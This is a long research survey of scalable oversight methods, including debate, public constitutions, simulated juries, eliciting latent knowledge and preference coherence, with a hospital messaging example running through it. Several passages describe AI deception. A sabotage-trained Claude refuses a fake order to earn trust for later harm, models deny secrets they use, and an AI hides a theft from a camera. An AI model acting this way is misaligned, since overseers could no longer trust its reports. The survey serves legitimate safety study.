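Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an honest debater can eventually force a dishonest one to say something the judge can see is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a long piece of code. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that one function gives the wrong result. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that depends on a shared library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

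Debate can greatly shorten the judge's work. If the debaters disagree about an argument with a million steps, they can settle which half contains the disputed step, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2^20 is just over a million.

Irving and his co-authors modelled debate using computational complexity theory. They assumed a judge who can solve only problems in the class P, where the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, this judge can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, a class that limits memory in the same way but allows far more time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how much of the transcript the judge must inspect and concludes that a few human judgements can be enough even for complex tasks.

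These proofs assume that the judge gets the final step right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get a check wrong, so its guarantees depend on how often that happens.

### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which researchers assign a single AI an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. A hospital that has only its aligner's report is in a similar position, though its aligner may be right more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and others in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes.

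In the early studies, by Michael and others (2023) and Khan and others (2024), debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the text that contained the answer. Debate may have helped partly by getting the debaters to quote the relevant passages. When Kenton and others (2024) removed this difference in access, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Two newer trials tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which GPT-4o argued from scientific sources and answered their questions.

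*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant took part in only one session, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Trial | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
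| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate improved accuracy in both trials, but roughly 30–40% of judgements were still wrong.

The second trial is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The people who saw a debate started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

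Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of groups of judges, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion between the judges didn't improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a developer can't assume that debate will help a small AI judge just because it helps people.

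Judges also respond to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most versions, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or heavy emphasis on an early claim, without changing the evidence in the story. Across 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. It may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

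The debaters in all three trials were existing models following instructions. None had trained against human judges, and such training would teach them which techniques work. In Google DeepMind's study, two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor misled the fact-checkers, but those fact-checkers hadn't faced trained debaters either.

### When the judge falls far behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which predict results in chess:

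chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the opponent's rating in a game is 400 points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins about one time in eleven. But general ability may matter more in one game than in another. Engels and colleagues had AI models of varying ability play four games, including debate and a game in which one model hides a flaw in code and another looks for it. They worked out from the results how a model's general rating affects its rating in each game.

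In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. This suggests that improving the judge is worth the effort. But when the system under oversight was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was only 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picked a side at random. At the same gap, the estimated success rate for hidden flaws in code was 10.0%.

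These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance of success each would all succeed only 59% of the time. The judges were all AIs, and the study used ratings from a public chatbot-comparison site as a rough measure of general ability. It doesn't measure how much more capable than a doctor an aligner could be before the doctor's verdicts became worthless.

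### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even to an opponent of equal ability. In 2020 Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements about the ranges is false. The honest debater has to say which one, but can only guess. If he picks a range with no factor, the judge sees him fail to refute the argument.

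The hospital could face a similar problem. A critic might know from patients' complaints that the conclusion of the aligner's report is false. But if that conclusion rests on five claims, each of which rests on five more, and so on for five levels, there are 3,125 claims at the bottom, and the critic can't win by saying that one of them must be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The two AIs have different jobs:

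1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, without having to find a false one.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.
4. In each round, the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, they compare its probability with a person's judgement.

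The prover earns a reward if it identifies whether the estimator's estimate was too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of the error. The estimator loses the same amount.

Suppose one of the report's five main claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can still reject the conclusion by saying that exactly one is false and that each has an 80% chance of being true. To gain from this, the prover would have to find a probability that is clearly wrong, but whichever claim it picks will be true about four times in five, as the estimator said. So hiding a flaw from both sides gains the prover very little on average.

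Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own against any dishonest prover with only somewhat more computation than the prover uses. For an honest prover to win as well, two conditions have to hold. The prover must be able to answer every question in its own breakdown correctly. The breakdown must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion:

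chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the highest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 20. The rules reject unstable arguments, even correct ones, because they provide no way to tell these arguments from obfuscated ones.

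The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The computation the proof allows the estimator grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and going from three at a time to ten multiplies it by about seven million. The reward the proof guarantees an honest prover is also small. With d levels of breakdown it is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for a ρ of 4 and five levels, while the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1. A reward this small might be hard to learn from in training. The original proof also contained an error, which three of the current authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

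Even when all these conditions are met, the proof treats the person's final judgement as the truth. So if every judge believes that frankness is always kind, even the best possible debate will lead to conclusions that fit this belief. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that arguments linking success in debate to honesty need assumptions about how developers train and deploy the debaters.

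### Disputing consequences and choosing ends

A debate about code might end on a question whose answer the judge can look up, such as which version of a library is in use, but a debate about the hospital's messages might end on whether a week of fear is worth two extra days of planning. One proposal is to separate the two kinds of question, with AIs debating what each policy would lead to and people choosing between the outcomes the AIs describe.

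For the hospital, the debate might produce a description like this, with invented numbers:

| Out of 100 patients with a fatal illness | Full prognosis in the first message | A call from a doctor within two days |
|---|---|---|
| Understand their survival odds a week later | 70 | 85 |
| Are alone when they learn | 60 | 25 |
| Stop chemotherapy within a month | 30 | 22 |

The AIs would argue over each number. One might object that 70 is too high because the survey left out patients who never replied, and a doctor could check whether that was true. The hospital could also try both policies and count the outcomes, if it was willing to expose some patients to the worse one. A panel of patients would then choose a column. They wouldn't need to follow the aligner's theory of how people take bad news, and they are well placed to say what matters most to patients.

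A description can carry a value judgement even if every number in it is right. If the aligner left out the row about being alone, the first column would look much better. An opposing AI could flag the missing row, but it could also flag fifty others, and someone would have to decide which of them matter. That decision depends on what is good for patients, which is what the panel was supposed to judge.

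Wording causes the same problem. "Stop chemotherapy" could become "choose comfort over treatment" or "give up on treatment", and all three could describe the same 30 people. The aligner's original belief included the claim that patients who know their odds make better decisions about treatment. That claim is only partly a prediction, because whether a decision is better also depends on how much a longer life is worth compared with an easier one. The AIs could agree on every fact about those 30 patients and still disagree about the claim. They would also have a reason to choose wording that favors their side, since the detective debates suggest that wording can change verdicts even when the evidence stays the same.

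The hospital could measure how much the description affects patients' choices. Two AIs with opposite aims would each write an accurate description of the same two policies, and the hospital would show each description to 200 randomly chosen patients. If 70% chose the first policy under one description and 68% under the other, the description would hardly matter. If the figures were 70% and 40%, whoever wrote the description could determine which policy most patients chose. Showing patients both descriptions might help, as might letting them hear from people who had learned their prognosis each way. But if both AIs overlooked the same consideration, both descriptions would omit it, and the test wouldn't detect the omission.

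Some patients also care about how an outcome comes about. A woman might object to being given her prognosis without being asked first, even if she was glad to have read it. A table of what happens afterwards leaves this out unless it includes a row for whether anyone asked her.

The separation therefore works best when people already agree on what matters and disagree about the facts. For appointment reminders, the hospital can probably list what patients care about in a few lines and let AIs argue about which reminder gets more people to turn up. The separation also makes changes in values easier to handle. If patients come to prefer reading bad news at home, the hospital can keep its predictions and ask a new panel to choose, as long as the table has a row for where patients were when they got the news.

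## Can people check a written account of their own values?

A panel of patients can choose between the two columns of a table, but the assistant will encounter thousands of situations that no table covers. The hospital could instead have the aligner write a general account of what patients value, and ask patients to correct it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the thousands of separate choices that paid raters make.

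Bridgers and her colleagues sketched a procedure for checking a written account of people's values in their exchange with Steiner. Carefully chosen and trained participants answer and discuss a series of questions. The AI turns their answers into draft principles and shows how it would act on them in particular cases. The participants object, and the AI revises the draft. The AI can challenge an objection that contradicts something they said earlier, so that they have to reconsider.

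### One round at the hospital

Suppose twelve patients answer questions about test results. Most complain about waiting, and several say that nobody should hide anything from them. The aligner drafts a principle, "Give patients their results promptly and in full", and all twelve approve it.

The aligner then shows them two cases. In one, a man with raised cholesterol gets his figures the same afternoon, and none of them object. In the other, a woman alone at eleven at night gets a diagnosis of a fatal illness and her survival odds, and nine of the twelve object. They had been thinking of their own results, most of which were minor. The aligner changes the principle to "Before a test, ask patients how much they want to read and when, and follow their answer."

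One patient now proposes that the assistant never send bad news after six in the evening. The aligner points out that she earlier said nobody should hold back her results without asking her. She thinks about it and decides that the rule should apply only to patients who choose it.

The hospital learned very little from the first vote, because nine of the people who approved the sentence rejected what it meant in practice. It learned much more from their objections, but they could object only to cases they saw. An aligner that believed in frankness might have seen nothing unusual in the late-night message and used only the cholesterol example to illustrate its principle. The hospital should therefore have someone else, such as a palliative care nurse, choose some of the cases.

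### Drafting principles from people's choices

Many people find it easier to judge a case than a principle, so an aligner could collect judgements first and work backwards. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, automated this. Their program starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer people preferred. A language model suggests principles that would explain each choice, the program merges near-duplicates, and a model tests how well each remaining principle predicts the choices. The goal is to find the list of principles c that maximises

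agreement(people's choices, a model's choices when it follows c), with at most n principles in c

To test the method, Findeis and colleagues reversed human judgements, so that the worse answer counted as better. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed judgements. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, its choices matched 66% of the reversed judgements on pairs it hadn't seen. The principles brought no improvement on the original judgements, because GPT-4o's choices already matched most of them.

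That last result makes some other evidence harder to interpret. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's constitution. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But a model can agree with people without any written principles, and OpenAI notes that this model had already trained on human preference data. The company could measure how much the Spec contributed by having the model rank the answers again without it.

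Inferring principles from people's choices can also reveal some that they would reject. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on about 13,000 human choices. In two of their three datasets, a preference for the "overly lengthy" answer correctly predicted 57% to 58% of the choices it applied to. In the third, a preference for numbered lists correctly predicted 73%, but it applied to only about one choice in eight. Few raters would defend wordiness as a value, so showing them this principle would let them correct a preference that a reward model would otherwise have learned.

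The method can't show that people followed a principle, and different principles may fit the same choices. Suppose the hospital's doctors consistently prefer messages with figures, but every patient in the sample had asked for figures. The doctors' choices fit both "prefer figures to vague phrases" and "answer the question the patient asked". The aligner could distinguish the two principles by asking the doctors about a patient who wants to know only whether she should come in.

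OpenAI compared two ways of turning choices into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted the changes. The researcher could infer from one conversation that participants would want the model to consider indirect suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but one researcher can't read a million people's reasons. After internal reviews, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and postponed or rejected others. It did not show participants the final wording, so it skipped the step where the people at the hospital discovered what they had approved.

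### What people mean when they approve a sentence

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't carry out, then took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using. The two texts shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

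Participants agreed on most statements, but vague wording makes agreement easy. The public's text included an instruction to "choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is too vague for anyone to oppose or for raters to apply. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use this example to argue that votes on short statements don't reveal shared values. Two people may both vote for a "fun" AI but have quite different behaviour in mind.

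In one study, a chatbot running GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. When someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to when making it. It summarised the answer on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Depending on the person, a card for honesty might list doubts about their own evidence or ways their words could mislead. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, and the whole process typically took 15 minutes.

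In the hospital, "be considerate" might become a card that lists what the assistant should look for: signs of how much a patient wants to know, questions she seems afraid to ask, and someone who could be with her. A doctor can check a message against the list, and a patient can say what the list leaves out.

To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When most said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows. When participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair.

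This result is encouraging, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The votes may partly measure how convincing its stories were, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts from users in future. The researchers could also write a story for each direction of change and show each version to a different group. Suppose 80% of one group called value B wiser after a story that moved from A to B. If 75% of the other group called A wiser after a story that moved from B to A, the votes would mostly reflect the stories. If only 15% did, the votes would probably reflect the participants' own judgement.

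The procedure that Bridgers and her colleagues describe has the same weakness when the AI challenges a person's account. A patient may have a good reason for wanting both full openness and no bad news at night, but be unable to explain it to an articulate aligner that has just called her inconsistent. If she gives in, the new draft will look more coherent but represent her less well. The hospital could record her objection before the aligner replies, then ask her a week later, with no AI present, which version she prefers.

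### Minorities, missing people and disagreement

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public constitution as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues did try to prevent a large group from overruling a small one. They sorted participants into two groups by how they voted and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

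Suppose 70% of the hospital's patients belong to one group and 30% to the other. With these invented figures, the study's threshold of about 0.72 would reject the first principle even though more than three-quarters of patients support it:

| Principle | First group agrees | Second group agrees | All patients | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the full prognosis at once | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
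| Ask patients first how much they want to know | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.77 |

This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the computer to recognise them as a group. Leaving out a divisive principle also means the assistant has to answer the patient without guidance on that point. Huang and colleagues did not address how to weigh conflicting principles and left the trade-offs to the model. They say that in practice such choices will need much more human input.

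No formula can include the views of people who didn't take part. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without the screening produced poor data. They recommend more teaching and more time for deliberation in communities with little contact with AI. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. A hospital panel would probably have few members who are dying, very frightened or unable to speak the local language, although the principles on bad news matter most to them. The hospital can pay for interpreters and visit patients on the wards, but some will still be too ill to take part.

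Klingefjord and colleagues found a hint that experience can count for more without anyone appointing experts. They tracked "Informed Autonomy", the value expressed most often by the women in the study who had considered or had an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose to the top when the researchers ranked values by following the arrows through the graph, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This is one value on one question, so it's too early to say whether the method would do the same for dying patients.

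Some disagreements will remain after any amount of interviewing. Klingefjord and colleagues leave these out of the graph. For conflicts that are really about power, they suggest a vote or separate models for different groups. OpenAI accepts that no single default will suit everyone and is considering several that reflect different outlooks. The hospital can let patients decide when to read their results. But it will need one rule for what the assistant tells a daughter who asks about her mother's scan, and some patients will dislike whichever rule it picks.

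### From the text to the behaviour

Even if the panel approves every sentence, and the sentences accurately state what the aligner believes (a separate question), the assistant may behave differently from what the panel expected.

Huang and colleagues trained two models identically, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Both differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity and equal treatment.

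The experiment shows that the text as a whole had some influence, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows a specific principle. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reports preliminary results showing that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May, though the company still saw considerable room for improvement.

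Anyone who measures this has to decide what the text requires, and AI judges often disagree about that. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. They collected answers from twelve models and had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found a possible violation in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%, and o3 in 35.5%. The judges' agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

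In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. One judge found nothing false in the curriculum and passed it. Another thought that leaving out two established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than carelessness.

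Sometimes no answer can comply with the whole Spec. Under the Spec, models should assume that users mean well and should also avoid harm, so a request for risky information with a plausible research purpose can force a model to break one rule or the other. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by finding requests to which the five OpenAI models gave very different answers. The judges faulted all five answers to 5.1% of these requests, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have to settle the matter, which gives them a lot of discretion.

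Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, and these models are no longer the newest, so the rates don't describe everyday use. Better models may agree more often about what a text means, but they could agree on a reading the panel never intended.

Developers can train a model on an AI's interpretation of the text. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how OpenAI did this. One model reasoned about how the Spec applied to difficult requests, another selected the best reasoning, and OpenAI trained the final model on the selection. If both models misread a principle in the same way, the mistake could enter training without anyone approving it.

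The hospital could use disagreement between models to choose cases for its panel. It would give several models the approved principles and the same 1,000 patient messages, then look for messages where the models' replies differ. One model might take "considerate" to mean waiting until morning, while another sends the news at once with a nurse's phone number. The hospital could then add the panel's verdict on that message to the constitution as an example. The panel should also see some messages on which all the models agree, because the models may share a mistaken belief about what patients want.

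### Simulating a jury

A constitution can't contain a verdict for every case. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Leike suggested teaching a model how people reach verdicts, so it can apply the same process to new questions. His examples included what an AI should say about abortion and, later, harder questions such as which drugs are safe enough to approve.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes a method in which the developer would first gather juries of ordinary people to debate difficult questions and vote on them. The juries could consult experts. A model would train on the transcripts and verdicts. When it faced a new question, it would simulate a similar debate and act on the result. An AI might need to do this several times in one conversation, which would be far too slow and expensive with real juries.

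Real juries could still check the simulation by debating new questions after the model has recorded its predicted verdicts. The hospital should choose some of the questions at random, because the aligner might otherwise pick ones whose verdicts it can easily predict. The hospital should also compare the real and simulated juries' reasons, since a simulated jury might approve a delay to save doctors' time when the real one approved it to spare patients a sleepless night.

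Even a good simulation will often differ from a real jury's verdict, because real juries don't always agree with each other. Suppose 60% of patients would support a policy after a debate, and thirteen of them, chosen at random, vote independently. A majority will support the policy 77% of the time, and two such juries will reach the same verdict only 65% of the time. If a simulation also matches a real jury 65% of the time, it is doing as well as a second jury would. But jurors who debate influence each other, so their votes aren't independent, and the hospital has to put some questions to two juries to find out how often real juries agree.

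The evidence so far is discouraging. All six simulated panels in the Korean reactor study reached the opposite verdict from the real panel. But the study didn't test Leike's proposal, because its models weren't trained on transcripts of real deliberations, as his would be.

The essay raises two objections that would apply even to a perfect simulation. Someone has to pick the jury, and a company might pick one that gives the verdicts it wants. The simulation could also tie the future to the opinions of a dozen people from one year. Random selection under outside supervision would help with the first problem. Developers could address the second by regularly convening new juries and retraining the model on their debates. OpenAI already treats its constitution as open to revision, calling it an "evolving document" in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But the essay points out that if the jury's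 values govern the AI, the jury might also have to agree to the updates.

### Who can judge the result of extrapolation?

In his subtitle, Leike describes his proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky defines it, in a passage Klingefjord and colleagues quote, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wished to be and had grown up further together. An AI would work out these extrapolated wishes and act on them where people's wishes agree.

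For a patient, this could mean asking what she would want if she understood her illness, were no longer in shock, and had talked to people who had been through it. Her answer might be very different from today's. The definition doesn't say how an AI should find out what she would want, and Klingefjord and colleagues object that people couldn't audit an AI that worked this out by observing and simulating them.

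Yudkowsky considered a safeguard he called the "last judge", a person who could look at the result of the extrapolation and veto it before the AI acted on it. But the judge would not have done the reflection that produced the result. A doctor from the days when his profession hid cancer diagnoses might well have vetoed a plan to tell every patient the truth, even though his own colleagues later concluded that they should. Extrapolation is pointless if people would approve only of what they already believe, but the judge can't act as a safeguard if she has to accept every result that surprises her.

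The veto can still help if the judge is more likely to reject wrong results than right ones. Suppose 90% of the results the AI might produce are right, and the judge vetoes half of those because they seem strange:

| | Wrong results she vetoes | Wrong results among those she approves |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | None | 10% |
| She recognises most bad results | 80% | 4% |
| The AI has learned to make bad results look acceptable | 10% | 17% |

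In the last row, her approval makes it more likely that the result is wrong. An AI that keeps revising its result until she accepts it could move her from the second row to the third. The judge is therefore most useful for catching failures that anyone would recognise, such as a plan that ends in mass death. She doesn't need to have done the reflection in those cases, and it may be reasonable to lose some good results to avoid an irreversible disaster. Her approval is much weaker evidence on subtler questions, such as whether people a century from now should still fear death.

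She could do some of the reflection herself. If she had a month to read and talk to people who disagree with her, she might come to understand a result she would have vetoed on the first day. Her conclusions would depend on her reading list, so she should choose it herself or get it from people who opposed the plan.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope people can check the reflection one step at a time instead of making a single final judgement. A very capable AI would add new values and arrows to the moral graph, and people would say whether each step was a gain in wisdom. In their study, 89% of participants whose value others had judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. This suggests people can recognise a better value they didn't think of, unless the AI-written stories persuaded them to endorse it.

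But the study provides evidence for only one step, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that longer chains need more research. Small losses would add up, as they do in a chain of overseers. If 89% of people accepted each step, only about 56% might accept all five steps in a chain. Someone could also accept every step and still reject the final value, much as the panel approved a principle and then objected to the message it produced. Showing people the first and last values side by side would reveal this, but it would also put them in the position of the last judge.

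## How can one tell what an aligner believes from what it says?

A panel of patients can correct an aligner's account of their values, but the aligner may have written whatever it expected them to approve. A correct answer to any human query has the same weakness. It shows that the system can work out which answer people want, but a system that only aims to pass needs that ability as much as one that serves people well.

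In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and then tested them. In one test, a simulated employee ordered the model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model looked up the override code he cited, found that it didn't exist, and refused. Anyone grading the reply alone would have passed it. But in its written reasoning, the model had called sabotage its hidden goal and noted that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later.

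An aligner that knows what is good for people might not report it truthfully or act on it. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The hospital's aligner could instead report truthfully that three in ten patients don't want to hear their survival odds right away, but still write training examples that give the odds to everyone, because frank examples earn a higher score.

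### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

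To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the AI has to represent the false picture somewhere in its calculations. "Knowing" here means only that the system contains information its predictions depend on. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that draws on the same calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

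Two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training: a direct translator, which puts what the AI has inferred into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
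| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A theft behind a false picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows don't distinguish between the reporters. The third could, but the picture misleads the people who write the labels. If such a case gets into the training data, its wrong label favours the simulator over the translator, so adding more labels of this kind could make the problem worse.

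In the hospital example, the false picture might come from a survey. Suppose the aligner predicts that 90% of the replies will be favourable, partly because it expects the most distressed patients not to reply. If reviewers ask whether the messages distressed many patients, a translator would mention the patients missing from the survey, while a simulator would give the answer it expects the reviewers to reach from the 90% figure.

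### A remedy and its counterexample

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the case herself. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, she might exploit one that the observers aren't checking. They would then say the diamond is safe when she knows it isn't. Unlike a translator, a reporter that imitates the observers would get this case wrong. The hospital could do the same with cases whose outcome a palliative care nurse knows but the reviewers don't.

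The counterexample is a better simulator, which could reason like an extremely thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would also match the operator's labels, and would fail only when the AI used a weakness that nobody could have found, such as one that depends on physics people don't understand. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but ordinary training may pick up useful patterns faster than assisted scientists can explain them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model that can explain why a protein folds the way it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts how it folds.

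Other remedies are meant to make training favour the translator even when both reporters give the same answers. For example, developers could penalise long computations, because looking up an answer in the AI's model of the world should take less work than simulating a person's reasoning. This fails if the model is so large that translating from it takes more work than simulating the person.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes totalling $274,000. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answer jumps when the world has barely changed. For example, in a series of ten thefts, a screen showing a false picture might go up faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator would report a theft in the first nine cases and a safe diamond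 in the tenth, while the translator would report a theft in all ten. But developers would have to use the AI's internal state to judge how much the world has changed, and that may be misleading. If the AI stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its internal state very little but represents a large change in the world.

ARC wanted a method that would keep working however capable AI became, so it rejected any method as soon as someone could describe a plausible AI on which it would fail. A method could fail this standard and still work on the hospital's aligner. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting the standard was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. According to *Returning to ARC*, a post by its new executive director, ARC now aims to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour and to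 use the explanations to detect misalignment. The original difficulty remains. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem in precise mathematical terms and say that a system could naturally generalise from its training to giving answers that people would judge true instead of honest ones.

Even a full solution would cover only part of what the hospital wants to know. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with plain factual answers, like whether the diamond is in the room. That would include "Was she alone when she read it?" but not "Was it good for her?" They hope that honest answers to factual questions will be enough for people, with AI help, to judge a predicted future for themselves.

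### What choices reveal

Another approach is to infer a system's values from its choices and ignore what it says about them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether models' choices across many scenarios fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a score such that the model always prefers the higher-scoring outcome.

No such function exists if the choices go round in a circle, as when the aligner prefers a phone call to an instant message, an instant message to a letter, and a letter to a phone call. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers to these three comparisons are circular, so answering by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time. A system that produces circles much less often has a fairly stable ranking. The paper finds that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and treats this as evidence that they develop value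 systems of their own.

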